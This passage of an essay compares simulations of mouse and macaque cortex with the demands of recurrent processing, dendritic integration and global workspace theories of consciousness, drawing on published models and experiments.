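The connection strengths, or weights, in the 2020 model needed a lot of manual tuning. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, automated this tuning with the methods AI developers use to train neural networks.

Their V1 model has about 67,000 neurons of 19 types and 24 million connections. To make training practical, the team gave up dendrites altogether. Each neuron is a point that follows an equation of this form:

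$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -\frac{V-E_L}{R} + I_{syn}(t) + I_{after}(t)$$

$C$, $V$ and $E_L$ mean the same as in the membrane equation for Blue Brain's neurons, and $R$ is the cell's resistance. $I_{syn}$ is the total current from the synapses, and $I_{after}$ is a current that follows each of the neuron's own spikes and then fades. The equation has no sodium or potassium gates. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the program records a spike, resets $V$ and keeps the neuron silent for a moment. The team took the settings from recordings of real cells, which gave 201 versions of the equation.

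Training repeats four steps:

1. Feed the network half a second of a grey screen and half a second of drifting stripes, through 17,400 thalamic units.
2. Measure the spread of firing rates in each cell type, how strongly the cells prefer particular orientations and directions of motion, and how synchronously the excitatory cells fire.
3. Compare these measurements with recordings from living mice. Add a penalty if the weights stray from the range of strengths that experimenters have measured between pairs of real cells.
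4. Work backwards through the simulated half-second to estimate how much each weight contributed to the total error, and adjust it slightly.

The fourth step is difficult because a neuron either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference and the program can't calculate which way to adjust it. Ito and colleagues adopted the usual solution, which is to treat firing as if it depended smoothly on voltage during the backward calculation. They also changed weights by multiplying them by positive numbers instead of adding to them, so that an excitatory weight can't become inhibitory, as it would if 0.3 were subtracted from a weight of 0.2. The training adjusts the connections within V1 and the background input, but it doesn't change the weights from the thalamus or add or remove any connections.

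The whole procedure takes about six and a half hours on one graphics processor. It is nearly the opposite of Blue Brain's approach, which forbids retuning synapses, so the better tests of this model use measurements that were not used in training.

The model did fairly well on these. The team had trained it only on grey screens and high-contrast stripes, then showed it 118 natural images that experimenters had also shown to mice. Training raised its similarity score, where higher means more similar to the mice, from 0.24 to 0.65 for the size of its responses and from 0.32 to 0.58 for its selectivity for particular images. At lower contrasts, the Sst+ and VIP inhibitory cells of the upper layers behaved differently from each other, as they do in mice. The model also predicted that one class of layer 5 cell would respond less reliably to images than the other excitatory cells in that layer,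 although they all had the same training targets. Ito and colleagues then found the same difference in the MICrONS data.

### The same activity from different wiring

The most important result for theories of consciousness is that networks trained without the penalty that keeps weights close to measured strengths matched the recordings about as well as those trained with it. Ito and colleagues trained ten additional networks without the penalty. These scored 0.70 for peak firing rates and 0.64 for orientation preference, compared with 0.73 and 0.68 for the earlier networks.

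But their wiring differed. In the constrained networks, excitatory cells in layers 2 and 3 had stronger connections if they preferred similar directions of motion. In the unconstrained networks, cells in those layers had weaker connections if they preferred similar orientations. Several other patterns changed or disappeared.

The weights strongly affect how the network responds to interventions. In the constrained models, the team silenced the third of the central area's inhibitory cells with the strongest output connections. These were only about 1% of all neurons, yet firing rose across the network and the cells became less selective. Silencing the third with the weakest output connections made many excitatory cells fire less, probably because those inhibitory cells mostly inhibit other inhibitory cells.

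A modeller could reproduce the recorded activity of V1 and still be wrong about which cells control which. This error would matter little to a theory that defines consciousness by patterns of activity, but a great deal to integrated information theory, which can't be applied to a brain model by checking its firing rates.

### Motor cortex at rest and during movement

Dura-Bernal, Neymotin and colleagues (2023), in *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits*, modelled a much smaller piece of tissue, a cylinder 300 micrometres across with 10,073 neurons and 30–35 million synapses. They focused on two kinds of excitatory cell in layer 5. Pyramidal tract (PT) cells send axons down to the brainstem and spinal cord, and intratelencephalic (IT) cells send theirs to other parts of the cortex and to the striatum, which lies beneath the cortex.

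The main PT cell model has 706 compartments, with extra calcium channels in a zone of its upper dendrite. Most other cells have only three or six compartments. This network is the smallest of the mouse models, but the only one whose main output cells have the active dendrites that some theories of consciousness require.

The extrinsic input is also more specific than Blue Brain's noise at the cell body. It represents two thalamic nuclei and five areas of cortex. Each region sends random spikes at a steady average rate to particular cell types, and its synapses lie on the parts of the dendrites where experiments have found them.

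To switch the model from rest to movement, the team raised the motor thalamus input's maximum firing rate from 5 to 10 spikes per second and reduced a current called $I_h$ in the PT cells from 75% to 25% of its full value. $I_h$ makes it harder for inputs on a cell's dendrites to add up. Noradrenaline, which rises during movement, reduces this current. The team then simulated two experiments on mice, in which researchers had either silenced the motor thalamus or blocked noradrenaline's receptors in the motor cortex.

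This table gives average firing rates in the lower part of layer 5, in spikes per second.

| Condition | Model | Mice |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Movement | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Movement, thalamus silenced | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Movement, noradrenaline blocked | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Rest, thalamus silenced | 3.9 | 1.1 |

The model roughly reproduces the ordinary change from rest to movement. Removing either input lowers activity during movement, but less than in the mice. At rest, silencing the thalamus nearly silences the mouse cortex but hardly affects the model.

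Dura-Bernal and colleagues tried to explain the misfits. Silencing the thalamus in a mouse also affects other cortical areas, which then send less input to the motor cortex, but in the model each input keeps firing at its assigned rate regardless of the others. When the team also turned down two of the cortical inputs, the resting rate fell from 3.9 to 2.8. For the noradrenaline experiment, they increased the potassium conductance of all the excitatory cells by half, since noradrenaline affects that too, and the rates moved much closer to the recorded ones. Both changes are plausible, but the team made them after seeing the misfits, so they are hypotheses to test in new experiments, not successful predictions.

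The rhythms are better evidence, because the team hadn't tuned the model to produce them. From rest to movement, the share of the local field potential's power in slow waves (below 4 cycles per second) fell from 0.39 to 0.06 in the model and from 0.21 to 0.06 in mice. The share in the gamma range rose from 0.36 to 0.72 in the model and from 0.23 to 0.58 in mice. PT cells produced 69% of the model's gamma power during movement.

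The model's predictions about PT cells themselves are less certain. In the model, their average rate rose from 1.5 to 11.9 spikes per second, and the deeper ones became strongly active only when both thalamic input and noradrenaline were high. The team suggests that IT and PT cells compete through shared inhibitory neurons, with IT cells dominating at rest and PT cells during movement. But the mouse experiment had recorded only three identified PT cells. One fired faster, as in the model, and the other two fired more slowly.

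In the simulation, "movement" refers to a pair of settings that the modellers chose because they accompany movement in a mouse. Nothing in the simulation moves, and the PT cells' spikes never reach a spinal cord. As with acetylcholine in the Blue Brain models, the cortex responds to a change of state that it does not help start. Silencing the thalamus or blocking noradrenaline in the model made its "movement" activity look much like its resting activity, so the difference between the two states in this model depends heavily on signals from outside the cortex.

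### The whole cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex at SC25, a supercomputing conference. The simulation has about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and it ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 processing nodes. The Allen Institute, which led the project with Japan's University of Electro-Communications, supplied the data on cell types and on connections between regions.

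Anton Arkhipov, the Allen Institute's lead scientist on the project, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that a second of simulated activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. He said that much smaller simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time. He also thought that a model of a macaque's whole brain, with six billion neurons, would fit on the same machine.

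The neurons are relatively simple, despite having hundreds of compartments. The developers of Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, call them "perisomatic" models, which the Allen Institute's documentation defines as having all their ion channels at the cell body. As in Blue Brain's models, an algorithm fits the channels' densities to recordings, but it uses a current of only one strength. The branches of the whole-cortex neurons therefore carry voltage passively, like those in the core of the 2020 visual model.

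Arkhipov also said that the synapses don't learn, the model has no neuromodulators, and its sensory input isn't very detailed. The published animation shows the cortex in a resting state. Running a model on a supercomputer, he said, "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He said the run had demonstrated "technical feasibility". The Allen Institute's announcement gives sizes and speeds but doesn't compare the simulated activity with recordings from mice.

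The simulation still answers one objection to cortex-only simulations, that they contain too little cortex to be worth considering, because it includes every cortical region. Whether those regions exchange signals in the way some theories require is a separate question. Even a complete cortex leaves out about six in seven of the mouse brain's neurons, which Arkhipov put at about 70 million in total.

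| | Visual cortex, 2020 | Visual cortex, 2026 | Motor cortex, 2023 | Whole cortex, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 52,000 detailed, 179,000 point | 67,000 point | 10,000, mostly simplified | about 9 million detailed |
| Dendrites | passive | none | active in the main output cells | passive |
| Input | movies, through a model thalamus | movies, through a model thalamus | random spikes from seven regions | little sensory detail |
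| Compared with recordings of | firing rates, direction preference, field potentials | firing rates and selectivity, including for new images | rest, movement and two blocked inputs | none announced |

### AI models that predict the brain without copying it

Many neuroscientists now simulate the brain differently, by training an artificial neural network on recordings until it can predict how real neurons will respond to something new. Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function* describes one such "digital twin", which was trained on 900 minutes of recordings from mice and predicts the responses of tens of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presents a model of the human brain's responses to complex stimuli, which Meta released in March 2026. Stanford plans to build a digital twin of the human brain, with five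 years of data collection, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

These models don't need ion channels, synapses or spikes, because their builders judge them by how well they predict brain activity. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes an exchange in *The Journal of Neuroscience* that November, in which Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

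One reason for doubt is that very different models can predict brain activity equally well. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), from the Kempner Institute, compared leading AI models that had seemed equally good at this. The researchers used each model to design images that should push neurons' firing to chosen levels, then showed the images to monkeys while recording from their brains. The models performed differently on this test. Similarly, Ito and colleagues' unconstrained networks matched the recorded activity with different wiring.

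A predictive model can still capture more about the mechanism than its builders put in. The mouse twin, for example, also predicted the anatomical type and location of neurons. The two approaches are beginning to merge. Machine Learning for Science (2025) introduced Jaxley, a simulator that trains biophysically detailed neurons by the same backward calculation that AI developers use. It can adjust the number of ion channels and the strength of connections to match recordings or to make the network perform a cognitive task.

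A model that perfectly predicted the responses of a seeing mouse's visual cortex might compute them in a single pass through its layers, without the loops that connect neurons in the cortex. Under a theory of consciousness that requires those loops, this model would differ importantly from a detailed simulation that copies them. A computational functionalist would first have to decide whether "the right computation" means only the right outputs or also the right steps to produce them.

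## Theories that look for feedback loops and active dendrites

The Dutch neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that a sensory signal becomes conscious when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones and the two influence each other. According to Lamme, a network that computes its responses in a single pass could predict a brain's activity perfectly and still see nothing. Dendritic integration theory, proposed by Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum, concerns the large pyramidal cells of layer 5, where many of these returning signals arrive. Both theories place much of what consciousness needs in fairly small circuits of cortex, so a cortex-only simulation is more likely to satisfy them than to satisfy most of their rivals.

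### The first sweep and the returning signals

When an image appears in front of a monkey, neurons in V1 begin to respond after about 40 milliseconds, and signals reach most of the other visual areas within about 100. Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, called this first wave of activity the feedforward sweep. During the sweep, cells already pick out edges, colours and even faces. Lamme claims that all of this is unconscious, and that experience begins only with recurrent processing, when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and neurons within an area exchange signals.

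The main evidence comes from masking, in which people often fail to see an image if a second one follows it within about a tenth of a second. Lamme, Karl Zipser and Henk Spekreijse (2002), in *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1*, recorded from monkeys that had to find a textured figure on a textured background. Normally a V1 cell first responds to the local texture, and later responds more strongly if that texture belongs to the figure. This later difference depends on feedback from higher areas. When a mask followed too soon for the monkeys to find the figure, the early response remained but the later difference disappeared.

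In *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex* (2007), Johannes Fahrenfort, Steven Scholte and Lamme found much the same in people. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp while volunteers tried to detect a textured square. When the square was masked, the volunteers were only guessing. Visual areas beyond V1 still responded early, but the later signals associated with feedback were missing.

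These experiments are good evidence that the feedforward sweep is not enough for seeing. They are weaker evidence that feedback within the visual system is enough, because a mask that stops the feedback also stops any processing that would have followed. Theories that require information to reach the rest of the brain can also explain the results.

### Whether one column is enough

A single simulated column contains many recurrent connections. Isbister's team measured their effect in the seven-column patch by comparing each population's firing rate with the neurons connected and disconnected. The effect grew from the upper layers to the deeper ones, so the team concluded that the deep layers depend more on activity generated inside the cortex. In the 2015 column, connections between cortical neurons also amplified the thalamic signal and passed on its timing.

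Whether the column satisfies Lamme's theory depends on what counts as recurrent processing. Lamme and Roelfsema included sideways connections within an area as well as feedback between areas. If sideways connections are enough, the column qualifies, but so does a slice of cortex in a dish.

The experiments favour a stricter reading, in which the feedback must come from another area. Masking removed a signal that depends on higher areas. Anaesthesia has a similar effect. In 1998 Lamme's group reported that V1 cells in anaesthetised monkeys still responded to the orientation of lines but no longer distinguished figure from background. Local connections survive anaesthesia, and the cells they link remain active, so local loops alone are unlikely to be what is lost. A column and the Allen Institute's models of V1 both fail this stricter test because they have no second area to send feedback.

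### Feedback between simulated areas

Connections between the subregions of the somatosensory model follow two patterns. In the feedforward-type pattern, axons from one region make most of their synapses in layers 1 to 3 of another, and in the feedback-type pattern they favour layers 1 and 6. These labels describe the layers where the synapses lie. All eight subregions belong to the primary somatosensory cortex, and most represent different parts of the body. They are not successive stages of analysis like V1 and the areas above it.

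Isbister's team showed that activity evoked by a simulated touch can spread from one subregion to others, but they did not report a signal returning to change activity where the touch had arrived. One of the paper's reviewers complained that the simulations did not address "feedforward, lateral, and feedback processing across interacting cortical areas", and also mentioned dendritic nonlinearities, the subject of the other theory. In reply, the team agreed that these topics would be interesting to explore and said their main aim had been to publish a well-characterised model for others to use.

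They also pointed to a follow-up study that had started on the first of them. In *A biophysically-detailed model of inter-areal interactions in cortical sensory processing*, Bolaños-Puchet and Reimann (2024) used the somatosensory model to build a smaller one with two areas, X and Y. According to its data page, *A biophysical model of two interacting cortical areas*, each area has about 200,000 neurons, and the areas are connected in both directions, with the layer patterns typical of feedforward and feedback connections. Thalamic fibres reach only X, which represents a primary sensory area, while Y represents the first area above it.

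This model produced the feedback loop that the theory requires. Bolaños Puchet (2025) reports in the doctoral thesis *Principles of inter-areal interactions in cortical sensory processing* that sensory input to X led to a response with two components, the first driven by the stimulus and the second by feedback from Y. Similarly, in V1 an early response to the stimulus precedes a later one that depends on higher areas. The published files include set-ups for blocking the connections from particular layers and for silencing neurons as the toxin TTX does, so other researchers can check what the second component depends on. Simulating five seconds of activity takes more than seven hours on 1,000 processor cores.

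The resemblance is limited. Y is a "higher" area only because of its place in the wiring. It has the same kinds of neurons as X, and the modellers did not design it to detect more complex features. In V1, the later signal also carries information that the early one lacks about which parts of the image belong together, whereas a second burst of activity in X could simply be an echo of the first. Still, the two-area model comes closer to meeting Lamme's condition than any single column, and it does so without a thalamus, a brainstem or a body. If the simple form of the theory is right and a simulation can stand in for living tissue, this model is a candidate for consciousness.

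The simulation of the whole mouse cortex should be an even better test, since it includes areas that form sensory hierarchies. But its builders haven't announced any results about feedback.

### Is recurrence too common?

Many readers will take that last conclusion as an argument against the theory, because feedback loops are common. The spinal cord and insects have them, and engineers have built them into artificial networks for decades. If any signal that returns to where it came from produces experience, then many things have experiences, including two neurons that excite each other.

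Lamme has replied partly by arguing, in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), that recurrence allows synapses to change lastingly, because signals going round a loop make the neurons at both ends active at the same time. The feedforward sweep is over too quickly to have this effect. NMDA receptors are the natural mechanism, since they pass current only when the receiving cell is already active. On this view, conscious processing is the kind of processing the brain can learn from.

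His other reply concerns the loops' function. In later papers he connects conscious vision to perceptual organisation, which means grouping edges and colours into objects and separating them from the background. This would exclude a pair of neurons and most spinal reflexes. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018) he accepted that many theories seem to imply that consciousness is extremely widespread, and asked whether they need a further ingredient to set a lower limit on it.

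The replies help, but they make a simple theory more demanding. If the theory also requires learning, the Blue Brain models can include it. In one version of the seven-column patch, calcium entering through NMDA receptors can produce lasting changes in synapses. That version doesn't have two areas, however, and the two-area model uses ordinary synapses, though the two could in principle be combined. If the theory instead requires perceptual organisation, no simulation discussed here has shown it, and a whisker flick contains no figure to separate from a background. A fair test would present X with two patterns that have the same local features but a different overall arrangement, and check whether feedback from Y makes the later response to them differ.

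### How a layer 5 cell combines two inputs

Much of the feedback in the cortex ends in layer 1, at the surface. The large layer 5 cells that it influences have their cell bodies far below, but each has a long apical dendrite that extends up to layer 1 and branches there into a tuft. Sensory signals, by contrast, mostly arrive close to the cell body.

If the dendrite were a passive cable, the tuft would hardly matter. A voltage that starts at $V_{tuft}$ would shrink with distance $x$ as

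$$V_{soma} = V_{tuft}\,e^{-x/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the distance over which it falls to 37% of its size. Reva, Rössert and colleagues (2023), in *A universal workflow for creation, validation, and generalization of detailed neuronal models*, describe the cells that the somatosensory model uses. They give a $\lambda$ of 264 micrometres for synaptic signals in the apical dendrite of their model cell, close to the 274 in recordings from real ones. At that rate, a 10 mV signal that starts 700 micrometres away would be about 0.7 mV by the time it reached the cell body.

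But the dendrite isn't passive. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, review how it amplifies what the tuft receives. Together with earlier work by Larkum, Julius Zhu and Bert Sakmann, their account gives this sequence:

1. Sensory input near the cell body makes the cell fire a spike. The spike travels down the axon and also back up the apical dendrite.
2. At about the same time, feedback reaches the tuft. If enough synapses on one thin branch are active together, their NMDA receptors open in a runaway process and produce a local "NMDA spike". One of these rarely makes the whole cell fire.
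3. NMDA spikes from several branches, and the spike coming up from below, meet where the apical dendrite first divides. This zone is rich in L-type calcium channels.
4. If the combined voltage is high enough, these channels open and produce a calcium spike, which is larger and lasts much longer than an ordinary one.
5. The calcium spike drives enough current down to the cell body to cause a rapid burst of spikes where there would otherwise have been one.

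Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann showed in 1999 that a single spike from the cell body makes a calcium spike much easier to trigger if tuft input arrives within several milliseconds of it. Calcium spikes cause bursts, so a burst is a sign that sensory input and feedback arrived together, though strong tuft input can also cause one by itself. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm (2018), in *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells*, describe the tuft as selectively amplifying relevant signals, and argue that both the level and the content of consciousness depend on this amplification.

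Dendritic integration theory adds a claim about states of consciousness. Suzuki and Aru call a cell "coupled" when activity in its upper dendrites reliably reaches the cell body, and "decoupled" when that activity fades on the way. They propose that layer 5 cells are coupled in a conscious brain, so activity can circulate between cortical areas and through the thalamus. When the cells decouple, the loops break and consciousness stops, although sensory signals can still enter the cortex. Decoupling would also give Lamme's theory a mechanism, because it removes much of the influence of feedback but leaves the feedforward sweep intact.

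### The anaesthesia experiment

Suzuki and Larkum tested coupling in mice in a 2020 study. To stimulate the tufts of layer 5 cells without stimulating the cell bodies, they built a tiny optical probe that shone light only on the upper ends of the dendrites, where light-sensitive channels let current in. They recorded the voltage outside the cells at points along the dendrites, both while the mice were awake and while they were under anaesthesia. Because the experimenters supplied the tuft input themselves, any difference between the two states had to come from how the cells handled it.

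In awake mice, the light quickly made the cells fire. Under anaesthesia, the signal faded on its way down and caused few or no spikes. The team found the same effect with isoflurane, urethane and a mixture of ketamine and xylazine, which act on the brain in different ways. Other experiments have shown that sensory input near the cell body still makes these cells fire during anaesthesia.

The team then looked for what controls this coupling. Blocking either of two families of receptor decoupled the cells, as anaesthesia does, according to *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a summary from ECN Berlin, the neuroscience community where the team worked. One family responds to glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, and the other to acetylcholine. Both are metabotropic, meaning they start chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly. Silencing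 the higher-order thalamus, whose nuclei exchange signals with the cortex rather than just relaying them from the senses, also decoupled the cells.

Later studies support parts of this picture. Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022), in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, found that different anaesthetics synchronized the firing of layer 5 pyramidal cells but not of any other type of cortical cell. Suzuki and Aru add that the change coincided with the loss and return of consciousness, and that the dendrites fell out of sync with their own cell bodies. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports simultaneous recordings from the dendrites and bodies of layer 5 cells in another area. Anaesthesia reduced dendritic activity by more than the change at the cell bodies could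 explain, but in this case the reason may be that less feedback reached the dendrites.

The evidence from sleep is less settled. Suzuki and Aru cite recordings in which the dendrites of layer 5 cells followed sleep spindles while the cell bodies did not, and they infer that sleep and anaesthesia share a mechanism. In a 2026 conference abstract from Berlin, *Somato-dendritic decoupling of L5 pyramidal neurons across sleep-wake states*, Seignette still treats this as an open question.

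None of these results shows that decoupling causes unconsciousness, because anaesthetics have many other effects that could be responsible. Ketamine is a difficult case for the theory because people often report vivid dreams after it, but the mice were also given xylazine, which makes the comparison hard. The decisive experiment would decouple layer 5 cells across the cortex of an otherwise normal, awake animal. If the animal behaved as before, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

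### What the simulated layer 5 cells contain

The Blue Brain neurons have more of this mechanism than one might expect.

| Part of the mechanism | In the somatosensory model | How the modellers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Spike that travels back up the dendrite | present | compared how it fades with recordings |
| NMDA receptors | present | fitted their properties to recordings, with no reported test for NMDA spikes |
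| Calcium channels in the apical dendrite | present, of two kinds | fitted the calcium level that a returning spike causes |
| Burst when the two inputs coincide | possible | no reported test |
| Metabotropic receptors that control coupling | absent | |

The fourth row matters most. Reva and colleagues tested how signals fade along the dendrite in each direction, which tests the cable but not the calcium spike. They say that calcium recordings from dendrites would help to constrain the model cells before anyone uses them to study how dendrites combine inputs. Even the fading matched the recordings only in model cells with dendrites of adult thickness, as in the 2015 column.

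The researchers' own analysis gives another reason for caution. They varied the cell's 31 fitted settings one at a time to see how much each affected the measurements used in fitting. Most had a clear effect, but the density of high-threshold calcium channels in the apical dendrite, which include the L-type channels, had very little. The recordings therefore barely constrain the component the calcium spike depends on, and the model cell might have the right number of these channels or far too few.

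This gap is not a limit of the method. Hay, Hill and colleagues, including Markram, had already used recordings from the dendrites of adult rats to build the cells in *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells* (2011), which were meant to reproduce both calcium spikes and returning spikes. Anyone can run the missing test on the newer layer 5 cell, because Reva's team published it as a worked example. The test would be to stimulate the cell body alone, then the tuft alone, then both together, and count the spikes.

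The absence of the metabotropic receptors is a bigger problem, since in this theory they control the switch between the conscious and the unconscious state. The acetylcholine that Blue Brain's researchers simulated in 2018 does not replace them, because it acts only on the cell body and on synaptic release, not on how well the tuft communicates with the cell body. Their simulated cortex switched to irregular firing, but the tufts of its layer 5 cells did not necessarily become more strongly coupled to their cell bodies. A supporter of the theory should therefore not accept the irregular firing as a sign of the conscious state.

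### Background input at the wrong end of the cell

The modellers injected all the background noise at the cell body. This was harmless for matching firing rates, but it matters a great deal for theories about feedback and active dendrites. In a living animal, much of the input from distant regions arrives in layer 1, at the cell's tuft. The simulation moves the effect of that input to the other end of the cell, where it makes the cell more likely to fire but cannot trigger an NMDA spike on a thin branch or raise the voltage around the calcium channels.

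The tufts still receive some input from neighbouring cells, from connections between subregions, and from the fibres of POm, a higher-order thalamic nucleus. But the synapses missing from the model include those that would carry feedback from areas outside the somatosensory cortex.

When touch signals spread between subregions, only layer 6 responded in the main target area, although the pathway also had many synapses in layer 1, where the layer 5 tufts branch. Layer 5 cells might have responded too if their tufts had been strongly coupled, so the tufts may not work well in the model. There are other possible explanations, such as too few active synapses in layer 1, and the modellers did not analyse the dendrites. Spreading the background input over the dendrites, as they have suggested, would be a first step towards finding out which explanation is right.

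### The loop through the thalamus

The theory also needs the higher-order thalamus, which lies outside the cortex. Layer 5 cells send axons to it, and it sends signals back to the cortex, which helps keep activity circulating. It also seems to keep the cells coupled. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* (2026) notes that silencing POm, a higher-order thalamic nucleus, with the drug muscimol decouples them.

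The somatosensory model's POm fibres only replay spikes that a modeller has listed, and their effect on layer 5 is probably too weak. Isbister's team compared the strengths of the model's thalamic connections with results from an experiment that activated bundles of real fibres, and found that the connection from POm to the excitatory cells of layer 5 was weaker than in the experiment.

How serious the missing thalamus is depends on its role. It might be an enabling condition, which consciousness requires but does not consist in. Suzuki and Aru lean towards this reading, speculating that subcortical structures may all act on consciousness through cortical mechanisms such as coupling. In that case a modeller could supply suitable spikes through the POm fibres, or set the dendrites to stay coupled, and a cortex-only simulation might still qualify as conscious under the theory. Alternatively,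 the loop through the thalamus could be a constitutive condition, part of what consciousness consists in. This reading better fits the theory's description of a conscious brain, in which layer 5 cells activate the thalamus and the thalamus activates the cortex in turn. Supplying spikes fixed in advance would then not be enough, because they would not depend on what the layer 5 cells do.

On either reading, the Blue Brain models as they stand do not meet the theory's conditions. They lack the receptors that control coupling, and nobody has shown that their dendrites produce the required bursts. Among the other simulations, the mouse motor cortex model comes closest, because its main layer 5 output cells have active dendrites that receive the background input directly. Its simulated noradrenaline, which helps dendritic inputs add up, is at least a rough substitute for the switch. However, the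 model's layer 5 cells cannot affect its thalamic input.

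## Theories that require brain-wide broadcasting or self-monitoring

Some theories define consciousness by how a whole cognitive system handles information, rather than by features such as feedback loops and active dendrites, which can fit inside a small patch of cortex. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, ties consciousness to the sharing of information across the brain. Higher-order theories tie it to a system's monitoring of its own states, and attention schema theory ties it to a system's model of its own attention. A simulated neuron can have every ion channel in the right place without contributing to any of these processes.

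### Modules, a bottleneck and broadcast

Global workspace theory holds that the brain contains many specialised modules that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. One may recognise faces while another plans movements. The modules compete to put information into a shared workspace that can hold only a little at a time, and the information that enters becomes available to all of them. According to the theory, information is conscious when it is in the workspace.

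Suppose a burning smell reaches someone's nose. If the smell wins the competition to be broadcast across the brain, it can make them remember that the oven is on, shout and run to the kitchen. If it loses, the brain's smell system may still register it, but with little effect on anything else.

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 19 researchers from neuroscience, philosophy and AI, broke the theory into four conditions of increasing strength:

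1. The system has several specialised modules that can work in parallel.
2. The workspace holds less than the modules could supply together, so a mechanism of attention has to select what enters.
3. Every module can use what is in the workspace, including the modules that process sensory input. Information must therefore flow back to the senses as well as forward from them.
4. The current contents of the workspace influence what enters next, so the system can consult one module after another. Someone planning a dinner party might look in the fridge, recall what the guests like and then imagine how a dish would taste.

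The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues added the claim that information enters the workspace through a process they call ignition. When a sensory signal is strong enough, activity spreads suddenly through a network in the frontal and parietal cortex and sustains itself there. Ignition is all-or-none, so a weaker signal fades without partly igniting the network.

In a 2018 experiment, van Vugt and colleagues trained monkeys to look in one direction if they had seen a faint stimulus and in another if they had not. Early activity in V1 depended on whether the stimulus was there. Later activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, depended on whether the monkey responded as if it had seen something, even when there was nothing to see.

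Critics object that such activity may reflect preparing a response rather than seeing. Claire Sergent and colleagues partly answered this in 2021 by finding that all-or-none activity persisted in frontal and parietal areas even when people did not have to report anything. But the theory did less well in the Cogitate consortium's large experiment testing it against integrated information theory. According to the Bernstein Network, a neuroscience organisation, the consortium found some information about conscious experience in the prefrontal cortex, but could not confirm the ignition that the theory predicts when an experience ends.

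### A model built to show ignition

Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated ignition in a small network with four levels of processing. Brief stimuli excited only the two levels nearest the input. Stimuli lasting longer than a threshold also reached the upper two, where feedback kept the activity going.

Twenty years later, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, with Dehaene as one of the senior authors, looked for the same effect in a model of 40 areas of macaque cortex (*A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, 2025). The strengths of the connections between areas come from measurements in monkeys. Each area contains two populations of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons, for a total of 120 populations.

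To imitate a faint flash, the team injected a small current into V1 for 50 milliseconds. The response in V1 grew roughly in proportion to the current and then died away. In an area of the prefrontal cortex called 9/46d, activity either fell back to its resting level or jumped to a high level within about 200 milliseconds and stayed there. The team counted sustained high activity as detecting the flash. For a flash of a given strength, only random noise determined the outcome, but stronger flashes were detected more often.

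A reduced model, with one excitatory and one inhibitory population, shows why there is no middle outcome. The team measured its excitation on a scale from 0 to 1:

1. Before the flash, excitation rests near 0. It could also remain stable near 0.5.
2. The flash temporarily removes the lower resting point, so excitation starts to climb towards the upper one. Noise makes the climb faster on some trials than on others.
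3. When the flash ends, the lower resting point returns, along with a tipping point at about 0.2.
4. If excitation has passed the tipping point, it continues upwards by itself. Otherwise it falls back.

Two trials that had reached 0.18 and 0.22 when the flash ended would therefore finish far apart. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting points.

The team had fitted the model so that area 9/46d would have two stable states, but about 17 areas ignited, mostly in frontal and parietal cortex. The connections between areas produced this network without further fitting. Ignition also required signals travelling up from the senses to act mainly through fast AMPA receptors, while slower NMDA receptors helped to sustain the activity. The settings that worked implied that NMDA's share of these receptors should fall from sensory areas to higher ones. Receptor measurements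 from 109 regions of macaque cortex showed the same trend, with a correlation of −0.81.

The model includes very little other biology. It has no cortical layers, neuron shapes, delays along axons or subcortical structures, and only one type of inhibitory cell. An injected current stands in for the signals that keep an animal alert. Ignition can also occur in simpler models. *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation* describes a model of the human brain that represents each region's activity by a single firing rate. *The cortical ignition is related to local and mesoscale features* (Castro and Orio, 2020) applies the same approach to the brain connections of macaques, mice, rats and fruit flies.

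Klatzmann and colleagues write that their model has the main characteristics of a global workspace, including sensory modules that compete for access. In the simulated task, however, only V1 received a stimulus, and the stimulus varied only in strength. High activity in area 9/46d can therefore indicate that something appeared, but little about what it was. A supporter of the theory who considers ignition sufficient for consciousness would have to treat the model's 120 populations as a possible conscious subject. But ignition more plausibly matters because other systems can then use the information to remember, plan or act, and no part of the model does this.

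### All-or-none bursts in the Blue Brain models

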